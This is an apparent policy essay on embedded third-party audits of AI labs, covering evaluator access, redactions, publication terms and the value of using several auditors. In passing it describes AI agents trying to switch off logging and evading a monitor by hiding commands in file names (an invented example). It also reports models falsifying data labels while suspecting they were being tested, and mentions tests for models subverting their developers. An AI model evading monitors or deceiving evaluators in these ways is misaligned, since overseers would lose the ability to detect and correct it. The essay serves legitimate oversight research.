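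Even so, the team produced a detailed account of an embarrassing incident within a month of agreeing the scope, though only after the damage had occurred. Tests of a finished model would also have come too late, as Apollo Research argues. To have a chance of catching something similar in time, evaluators would need to be inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

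After the company heads made their pledges in September, Anthropic began work with three outside organisations, and OpenAI signed agreements with four in November. The table compares the arrangements. A dash means no information.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Duration | Staff | Access | Supervision | Disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Attack models, assess alignment, test safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business | — | — | — |
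| Anthropic: METR | Amodei's brief for embedded evaluators: safety commitments, incidents, training | — | A METR team | "Employee-like" | — | — |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Biological risks | — | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developer | Four months | Six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | OpenAI pre-approves staff contacts | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work |
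| OpenAI: Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | People whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| OpenAI: METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets priorities within agreed limits | — |
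| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal workings | — | Interpretability researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | — | — |

The table has more entries for OpenAI largely because Apollo Research and Transluce published many of their terms. The gaps in the Anthropic rows aren't evidence that Anthropic's evaluators have more freedom.

At Anthropic, METR's team has the broadest access on paper. METR had already tested some of the company's monitoring in March, and on 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. METR had given the public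 information about Anthropic's internal work that nobody could have learned by testing the company's products.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three areas for such work:

- Alignment assessments would examine a company's internal incidents and ask whether its training could be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- Control assessments would ask whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
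- Assessments of research acceleration would measure how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI's abilities inside the company.

METR's work at OpenAI starts with alignment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misaligned behaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed to test the company's monitors again, after a recent exercise in which METR tried to defeat them.

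Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff can also run some of their own tests on the models they receive. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace but pays no fee.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. These routes let Transluce appeal to people above the managers whose work it is examining. But they are all within OpenAI and its foundation, so Transluce's strongest remedy against a final refusal is to publicize the refusal.

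Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's findings is its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like" contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Finding and fixing problems during training may do more for safety than another public report, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent conclusion about a stated safety claim. OpenAI's announcement would be clearer if it separated this kind of help from auditing.

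### Did OpenAI provide employee-like access?

By the evaluators' own accounts, OpenAI's pilots do not provide the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo Research has said its terms don't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

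Employees don't have unlimited access either. Companies restrict sensitive projects to the people who need them, and OpenAI's own researchers could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter makes a fairer comparison by requesting the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. These employees could normally follow a problem from one model to another, ask any colleague about it and look up what people wrote when it first appeared.

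OpenAI's evaluators are more restricted than this. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting is reasonable for anyone entering a secure building, but OpenAI could use it to exclude people who have criticised the company.

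Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of OpenAI's most sensitive research tools and models, chosen because they matter most for current safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists its protocols, which include a secure environment on its premises and procedures for changing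 the scope.

There are good reasons to start carefully. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models. Slack also contains a lot of private and irrelevant material, and staff might stop writing frankly there if they knew outsiders were reading it.

Security is a weak reason to limit an evaluator to part of one training run, since the evaluator could study a second run on the same locked-down computers. OpenAI could also let evaluators search selected Slack channels under supervision, or request all messages about a particular incident. Limited staff time is a better reason for a narrow scope, and it may be sensible for both sides to learn from a small project first.

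The narrow scope matters most if Apollo's conclusions are favourable. If Apollo finds no incentive for subversion in the part of training it can see, there could still be one in the rest of that model's training or in the training of any other model. EconoTimes reports that Nightingale's researchers have warned that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

The pilots still go well beyond sending questions to a model from outside. Apollo is due to see training records, and Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Both can explain publicly how the limits they worked under affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should make it easier to tell whether a gap in the audit was Transluce's choice or OpenAI's.

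Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. If OpenAI widens the scope then, its claim to have limited these pilots in order to learn will be easier to believe.

### Why auditors need candid talks with staff

Employees can explain the company's records to auditors and tell them about worries that nobody wrote down. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

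In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the researchers had huge amounts of text from the agents, but they learned only from talking to an OpenAI researcher that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many agents accepted requests from strangers on the message board. The team couldn't follow it up because questions about training were out of scope, but the report gives readers a specific explanation that someone else could test.

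Auditors' conversations with employees are useful only if the employees feel free to give unwelcome answers. An engineer is less likely to say that a launch was rushed if a manager is in the room or will hear about it later.

In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak with more people.

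If the company lists the staff whom evaluators may interview, those staff know that they may talk, and evaluators don't interrupt everyone else. But the company could, even unintentionally, list only people who share its view of a problem. Someone with a serious concern who isn't on the list must also reveal themselves to the company before they can explain it to evaluators.

Apollo also can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

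One argument for the attestation rule is that employees can misremember or misunderstand projects outside their own area, and an auditor shouldn't report one person's remark as a fact about the company. The rule also makes OpenAI formally responsible for a statement that it might otherwise disown. But a request for attestation can expose the source. If only three people knew that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI will have a good idea of who told Apollo.

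Auditors can reduce this risk by looking for a log or document that establishes the same fact, instead of asking for an attestation based on the conversation. They can also interview many people, including some picked at random from a staff list, and ask them all similar questions, which makes an awkward fact harder to trace to one person. Both methods require access to more than a short list of approved contacts.

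### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

This problem became more pressing when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The news came on 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge and more than six weeks before OpenAI announced its pilots.

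CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the researchers violated company protocols for handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed this and that the case involved a "significant breach of trust". The researchers say working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

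Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes helping evaluators can still give them something the company never agreed to share, and a company can have rules so broad or unclear that ordinary work with evaluators breaks them. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing before. The investigation OpenAI cites was its own, so it doesn't settle the matter for anyone who doubts the company.

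Even if the dismissals were fully justified, other employees may have become more cautious about talking to evaluators. Someone unsure whether a fact is confidential now has a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Auditors would have trouble noticing this, because an employee who is holding back can look just like one who has nothing to report.

The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators. Employees who help evaluators need similar protection, and clear written rules would be a good start. Before an audit begins, the company could list the few subjects that staff may not discuss, such as customers' data or the details needed to copy a model, and state that they may discuss everything else within the audit's scope. An employee who follows these rules should be safe from discipline even if the finding embarrasses the company.

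Some disputes would remain, and the company shouldn't be the only judge of them. It could agree to notify a board committee before disciplining an employee for something they told an auditor, and to let the auditor give evidence about what the employee shared. This would slow the company's response to a real leak, so it should still be able to suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems immediately. The committee could then decide whether the employee had broken the rules before the company dismissed them.

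## Publishing the findings

Auditors who have read a company's logs and talked to its staff have to tell outsiders what they found, but the company usually has a say in how much the auditors can disclose.

### What publication is for

A published report lets other experts check the method. They may notice that the auditors tested an old version of the model, or that an AI system graded the answers and nobody checked its grades.

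A good report also states how much confidence its results deserve. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers who saw only the 0.17% figure would probably have found it very reassuring. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's text included suspicions that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

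Publication also makes it harder to hide a bad result. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each audit has a 60% chance of finding it. A single audit will miss the fault 40% of the time. A developer that commissions three audits without announcing them has a 78% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.6³, if the audits succeed or fail independently), and it can publish one clean report and withhold the other two. If the auditors announce each audit before it starts, readers will know that two reports are missing and can ask why.

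### What a report should contain

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for the context readers need, with a template and checklist based on a survey of 25 earlier works. An audit card gives the background to an evaluation and explains the auditors' main choices. The idea comes from model cards and system cards, in which developers describe their own models and products. Auditors can publish a separate card or add the same information to an existing report.

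Canada's innovation department recommends similar contents in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of an international network of government institutes. Neither format is specific to evaluators who work inside a company, whose reports also need to explain what the company allowed. A full report on such an audit would cover:

- **Claims.** The exact wording of each claim, and any claims that the company would not let the auditors test. OpenAI's own definition of a safety claim, as Constantin reports it, calls for the risks and conditions the claim covers, its assumptions and its limits.
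- **Methods.** The version and settings of the system, how the auditors chose their tests, and how they scored the answers. If an AI system did the scoring, the report should say how many of its scores a person checked.
- **Access.** What the auditors requested, what they received, what the company refused and how long they had.
- **Results.** The numbers, with their uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.
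- **Disagreements.** Where the auditors differed from one another or from the company's staff, and the company's reply.
- **Payment and ties.** Who paid, what the company provided free, and any other relationship that a reader might want to know about.
- **Redactions.** What kind of material the company removed, on what grounds, and how this affects each conclusion.

A shared checklist makes omissions easier to see. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied a reporting standard called STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025. They examined which details of their methods developers included or left out when reporting tests for chemical and biological misuse.

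Auditors can also report what they were unable to see. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR reported that OpenAI had implemented 5 of 6 high-urgency recommendations, and 8 of 17 overall. It also said that OpenAI had not shared its risk thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Readers can therefore tell that METR examined how OpenAI measured the risk but had little basis for judging how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

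### The negotiations over editorial control

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

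According to these sources, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One said the two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that material a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

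*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the sources' account was not true of all its evaluators. It said its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms must let Anthropic check and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were substantial.

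Two anonymous sources are limited evidence, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to sign off a report is editorial control, even if temporary. Inexperienced evaluators may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could send them corrections or publish a response without needing a veto. If the new firms include Accenture, which already has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, the veto would make it even harder for readers to trust a favourable report.

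The proposed ban on working at two companies would reduce the risk of leaks with few drawbacks if it applied to individuals. But applying it to whole organisations would have stopped METR from working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so from comparing their practices at first hand.

### The publication terms

OpenAI's terms had been stricter a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts also defined confidential information to include the testers' own work and the terms of the contract, so testers needed permission even to disclose those terms.

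OpenAI said that it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It approved several, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, but readers could not know what it had declined to approve.

The table compares those contracts with the arrangements that the companies and evaluators described in October and November 2026. A dash means no information.

| Arrangement | Company's power over the report | What it can keep out | What evaluators can say about the limits |
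| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Written approval before publication | Confidential information, including the output of unreleased models | Nothing about the contract's terms without permission |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Advance copy; may request redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
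| OpenAI and Apollo Research | May request redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Anthropic and established evaluators | Evaluators decide what to publish | — | — |
| Anthropic and new firms | Review and sign-off | — | — |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company should not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, include this rule. Transluce's published summary of its terms omits the rule and allows redactions of any "non-public information", which could describe almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

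The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will test at least one such model but will publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who had discovered that model's behaviour beforehand could not have published the results. Embedded evaluators are supposed to reveal risks inside the company, so this restriction removes much of their value to the public.

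OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix a problem before publication. This can prevent harm if the delay has a limit. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish after telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a publicly available system. It can agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. However, binding agreements can override the policy's usual practices, so the 60-day limit may not apply to work done inside a company.

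The agreements also need to specify who decides when an evaluator rejects a redaction. Transluce can appeal only within OpenAI and its foundation, so OpenAI has more power over redactions than the word "request" suggests.

### Meta-transparency

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency". It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of their pilot. The right lets Apollo tell readers that some of the evidence supporting a conclusion is missing from the report, even when it cannot publish that evidence.

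Auditors can disclose what a company withheld or redacted without revealing much about its trade secrets. A statement such as "OpenAI did not let us examine the second half of the training run" reveals almost nothing about how the training worked, but it shows readers that a favourable conclusion does not cover that half. Such disclosures also discourage unnecessary redactions, because readers will wonder what the company removed.

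Apollo used this freedom in early December, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, when its head of research publicly complained about the narrow scope. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Under the 2025 contract terms, an evaluator making a similar complaint would have risked breaking its agreement.

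The exchange also shows a weakness of meta-transparency. Outsiders heard two conflicting descriptions of an agreement they could not read in full. If the companies published the clauses on scope, access and publication, anyone could compare them with what happened. The companies could still withhold details such as the price of a contract or the layout of a secure room.

An evaluator may also be reluctant to use the right for fear of losing access. Requiring every report to include a section on access and redactions would help, because including one would no longer look hostile.

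Even an honest description of limits can't replace evidence. If Apollo says that redactions weakened its conclusion about training incentives, readers know to be cautious, but they don't know whether the missing material was alarming or harmless.

### Reasons for keeping some things secret

Companies spend heavily on training methods that a competitor could copy from a detailed report. If every audit exposed these methods, developers would have a strong reason to admit as few auditors as possible. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a passage removed from a report contained a valuable secret or an embarrassing mistake.

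Publication can also help attackers. ISED warns that a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would amount to instructions for doing so. It recommends that evaluators withhold such details from the public but consider sharing them securely with the developer and government institutes. If a dataset is dangerous, evaluators can publish how they built and checked it rather than the data itself, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

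The case for delaying publication depends on the type of problem. Transluce distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which have a specific and feasible fix, from behavioural flaws such as sycophancy or manipulation of users. Telling the developer first makes sense for a vulnerability, since attackers could exploit it before it is fixed. A behavioural flaw may have no known fix, and publishing it could help people choose a safer product. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of behavioural flaws.

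Some secrecy protects the tests themselves. If evaluators publish all their questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will no longer show how the models handle new questions. ISED suggests keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the private and public ones. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest that the model had seen them in training.

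Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Employees may speak more freely if nobody will publish their names, and a company might record fewer of its doubts if it expected all of them to be published. But auditors can often publish what they learn without identifying the people who told them.

These are all good reasons to withhold particular details, and sometimes to delay a whole finding, but much weaker reasons to hide a conclusion permanently. Auditors can usually report that a safeguard failed, and how often, without explaining how to defeat it.

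### One finding, redacted in two ways

An invented example shows how much depends on which details a company removes. Suppose auditors write:

> The company claims that its monitor flags at least 85% of attempts by its AI agents to switch off logging. We conclude that this claim is false. We planted 200 attempts on services where the monitor was running, and it flagged 148 (74%). Of the 52 it missed, 41 hid the command in a file name. The monitor has also been off since August on three of the company's eleven internal services (Heron, Tern and Plover).

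The company asks for some redactions, and the public version reads:

> The company claims that its monitor flags at least 85% of attempts by its AI agents to switch off logging. The monitor is (REMOVED: design details). We planted 200 attempts on services where it was running, and it flagged 148 (74%). Of the 52 it missed, 41 (REMOVED: method of evasion). Since August, the monitor has been off on three of the company's eleven internal services (REMOVED: names). We conclude that the claim is false.

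The redactions protect the company's design and make the weakness harder to exploit, but readers can still check the conclusion. With 148 successes in 200 trials (74%), the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the claimed 85%. The monitor also covers only eight of the eleven services. If agents were equally likely to target each service, it would flag only about 54% of all attempts (74% × 8/11).

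Now suppose the company removes different details:

> The company claims that its monitor flags at least 85% of attempts by its AI agents to switch off logging. The monitor is a classifier trained on 40,000 labelled transcripts. We planted (REMOVED: confidential) attempts, and it flagged 74%. (REMOVED: confidential.) We conclude that the claim is false.

Readers of this version can't tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion, although the conclusion is the same and there is more detail about the monitor's design. A score of 74% might mean 17 successes in 23 trials, which would give an interval of about 54% to 87% and leave the company's claim plausible. Readers also wouldn't learn that the monitor was off on three services, which is arguably the worst part of the finding. They couldn't tell from the label "confidential" that either kind of information is missing.

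A company should have to meet a higher standard before it removes the number of trials, the failure rate, the dates or the share of systems that the auditors examined. These details are seldom useful to a competitor or an attacker, and readers need them to judge the conclusion.

### Between secrecy and full publication

Auditors can give different readers different amounts of detail. ISED suggests one version for the public, a more sensitive one for trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings for the developer so it can fix the problems. Transluce's agreement already does this in part, since the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. This prevents managers from hiding a bad result from the people who oversee them.

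But a board committee may share the company's interest in keeping bad news private. A regulator is better placed to notice if the public summary leaves out the main problem, and it can compare reports from several companies. California law already requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note. A developer's own summary is less useful for this purpose than the auditor's full report. A regulator would need staff who could understand that report and systems secure enough to store it.

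A list of redactions requires fewer resources and no new institution. For each removal, it would give the location, the approximate length, the type of information and the conclusion affected. In the invented example, the entry "number of trials removed" would alert readers at once. The auditors should write the list, because the company could choose misleading labels.

An outside referee could check those labels by reading both versions and deciding whether each removal was justified, or at least stating publicly whether the redacted report gave a fair impression. Something similar happened when METR saw the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's own 2025 report on sabotage risk. But a referee is another person who could leak secrets, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing an auditor. The company and the auditor could agree on a referee before the audit starts, when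 neither knows whom the findings will embarrass.

Every audit should include the list of redactions, since it takes almost no effort to produce. Referees are worth the extra effort when the two sides disagree about a removal that affects a conclusion. They should work to a deadline, after which the auditor can publish the conclusion and the basic numbers unless the referee has found a specific danger in doing so. Otherwise, a company could keep a finding unpublished by prolonging the argument until the model it concerns is obsolete.

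## Using more than one auditor

The main argument for using more than one auditor is that a reader with only one audit report, even a complete one, can't tell what its auditors overlooked. A second audit by different people gives the reader something to compare the first with.

### What a second auditor adds

No organisation is expert in every risk. A biologist who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work may not know how to look for a hidden trigger in the model's weights. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add expertise and "robust methodological independence".

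Auditors with the same goal may also get different results because they have different tools. In the auditing game from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the team without the weights and training data did not find the model's hidden objective, so a developer that had hired only that team would have received a clean report.

A sole auditor is also easier to capture. If only one organisation understands a developer's systems, regulators can't easily replace it, even if it becomes careless or too friendly with the developer. An auditor that expects a second team to examine the same safeguard has more reason to be careful, which was the idea behind the back-checks in Gujarat.

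On the other hand, a developer with several auditors to choose from can more easily drop one that objects to its terms. Auditors can resist this if they all insist on the same minimum conditions, such as those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

### Kinds of variety

A developer could hire four firms that all run nearly the same tests. Auditors can differ in more useful ways:

- **Subject.** One auditor might study biological risks, another cyberattacks and another the effects of chatbots on mental health.
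- **Method.** OpenAI asks some outsiders to run their own evaluations, some to review its methods, and some to try out a model on real tasks from their own professions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems, describes a similar contrast in hiring software. Auditors of one product, pymetrics, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. Auditors of another, HireVue, read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company.
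- **Institution.** A government institute may have classified information about weapons. A university can spend years on a method that no client would pay for, and a newspaper can investigate a company that never invited it. The UK AI Security Institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to test among the advantages of independent evaluators.
- **Viewpoint.** People who live with a system's decisions may see a harm in behaviour that a specialist would consider normal.

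Auditors from different institutions can still share funders, former colleagues and a view of which risks matter most.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends matching the testers to the purpose of the test. To find unforeseen harms, a developer needs a broad group of people who are free to use the system in realistic ways. To test a particular safeguard, it may do better with specialists who know how to draw out the behaviour that the safeguard should stop.

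### How many flaws several auditors find

Suppose each of three auditors finds half of a model's flaws. If their results are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so together they find 87.5% of the flaws on average.

Now suppose that none of the three auditors can detect 30 of the flaws, perhaps because they all use the same kind of test. Each still finds 50 flaws, all from the other 70, and so misses 20 of those 70, or 2/7. The chance that all three miss any given one of the 70 is (2/7)³, or about 2.3%, which amounts to about 1.6 flaws. Adding the 30 undetectable flaws gives about 31.6 missed, so together the three auditors find only about 68% of the flaws.

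Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the general formula for the share of flaws that escape:

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Here γ is the share of flaws that no auditor on the panel can detect, q is each auditor's chance of missing any other flaw, and k is the number of auditors. Adding auditors shrinks the second term but does not change γ. The model comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup components that fail together.

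The table applies the formula to various panels. "Similar" auditors each find half of all flaws and share the 30% blind spot. A "different" auditor is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not the others can find it.

| Panel | Flaws found |
| --- | --- |
| One similar auditor | 50% |
| Two similar auditors | 64% |
| Three similar auditors | 68% |
| Ten similar auditors | Just under 70% |
| Two similar auditors and a different one who finds half of all flaws | 82% |
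| Two similar auditors and a different one who finds a fifth of all flaws | 71% |

The last row shows that adding a rather poor auditor with a different blind spot to the first two helps more than adding any number of similar experts. Variety therefore matters more than number, at least when the shared blind spot is this large.

Nobody knows how independent the errors of real AI auditors are, but evidence from other fields suggests that people overestimate this independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent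 votes.

Three organisations may be less varied than they look if they all use the same AI model to read transcripts. The problem is worse if that model is related to the one being audited, as in the Hugging Face investigation, because the two may miss the same things.

### What disagreements reveal

Two auditors may disagree because one made a mistake or because they answered different questions. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica audited a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had more often labeled Black defendants than white defendants as likely to do so. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

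Both findings can be true. For example, one group might have 100 people and another 200, with 50 people in each who will reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in each group, 35 of them correctly, so a flag is equally reliable in both. But it wrongly flags 15 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group (30%) and 15 of the 150 in the second (10%). Someone who read only one analysis could easily have missed that there were two kinds of fairness to choose between.

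Public cases in which two organisations reached opposite conclusions about the same frontier model are hard to find. Most measurements of disagreement between evaluators come from AI systems that grade other AI systems, and these graders often disagree about what the criteria mean. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's written rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For instance, the judges could disagree about whether deliberately leaving out some facts breaks a rule about being factual.

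Disagreement can also expose a method that looks reliable only because it is consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 task attempts by AI agents. Two of them, the benchmark's built-in scoring and an AI judge, are often treated as interchangeable, but they gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of attempts. When the judge scored an attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so rerunning it would not have revealed the problem.

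A majority vote doesn't always help. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI auditors checked 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts in the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, while a majority vote flagged 29.5%. A comparison with human experts suggested that the AI auditor graded whether the text looked like a proper derivation, while the experts checked whether the solution had carried out the steps that mattered. Voting would not fix that weakness. Auditors should find out why they disagree before combining their verdicts.

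### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered, and published the results on 27 August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

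In tests for hallucination (making up facts), OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Claude generally resisted jailbreaks less well than these two, though in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI also valued Anthropic's tests in less conventional areas, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

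OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models provided useful extra evidence but were not an independent audit. Each company had a commercial reason to find fault with its rival, and both had an interest in the public trusting the industry. OpenAI tested Claude through a public API, so it couldn't examine Anthropic's training or unreleased models.

The scores were also hard to compare. For one test, OpenAI took conversations that human attackers had used successfully against particular OpenAI models and replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, as one would expect, since the attacks were designed for other models.

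Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms, according to Techzine. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had been close to a second exchange.

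Competition law may discourage such exchanges, because cooperation between rivals can look like collusion. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Alternatively, a government institute could run both companies' tests on both companies' models. This would keep the variety of tests without relying on a rival to report the results fairly.

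### Involving the people a system affects

*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that audits directly involve the people an AI system is most likely to harm. They can help choose which harms to test, write realistic test cases and judge whether an answer would hurt them. Twitter's users, for example, noticed bias in how its software cropped photos. In 2021, Twitter published the code and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias and potential harm.

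Such participation can become a formality. The human-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed forum, in 2020 because it saw civil society's role there shrinking. Participants have more influence if they join before the auditors set the scope, and Bogen recommends paying them so that more people can afford to take part. But participants don't replace specialists, since using a chatbot every day is unlikely to reveal a hidden objective.

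### Legal protection for outside researchers

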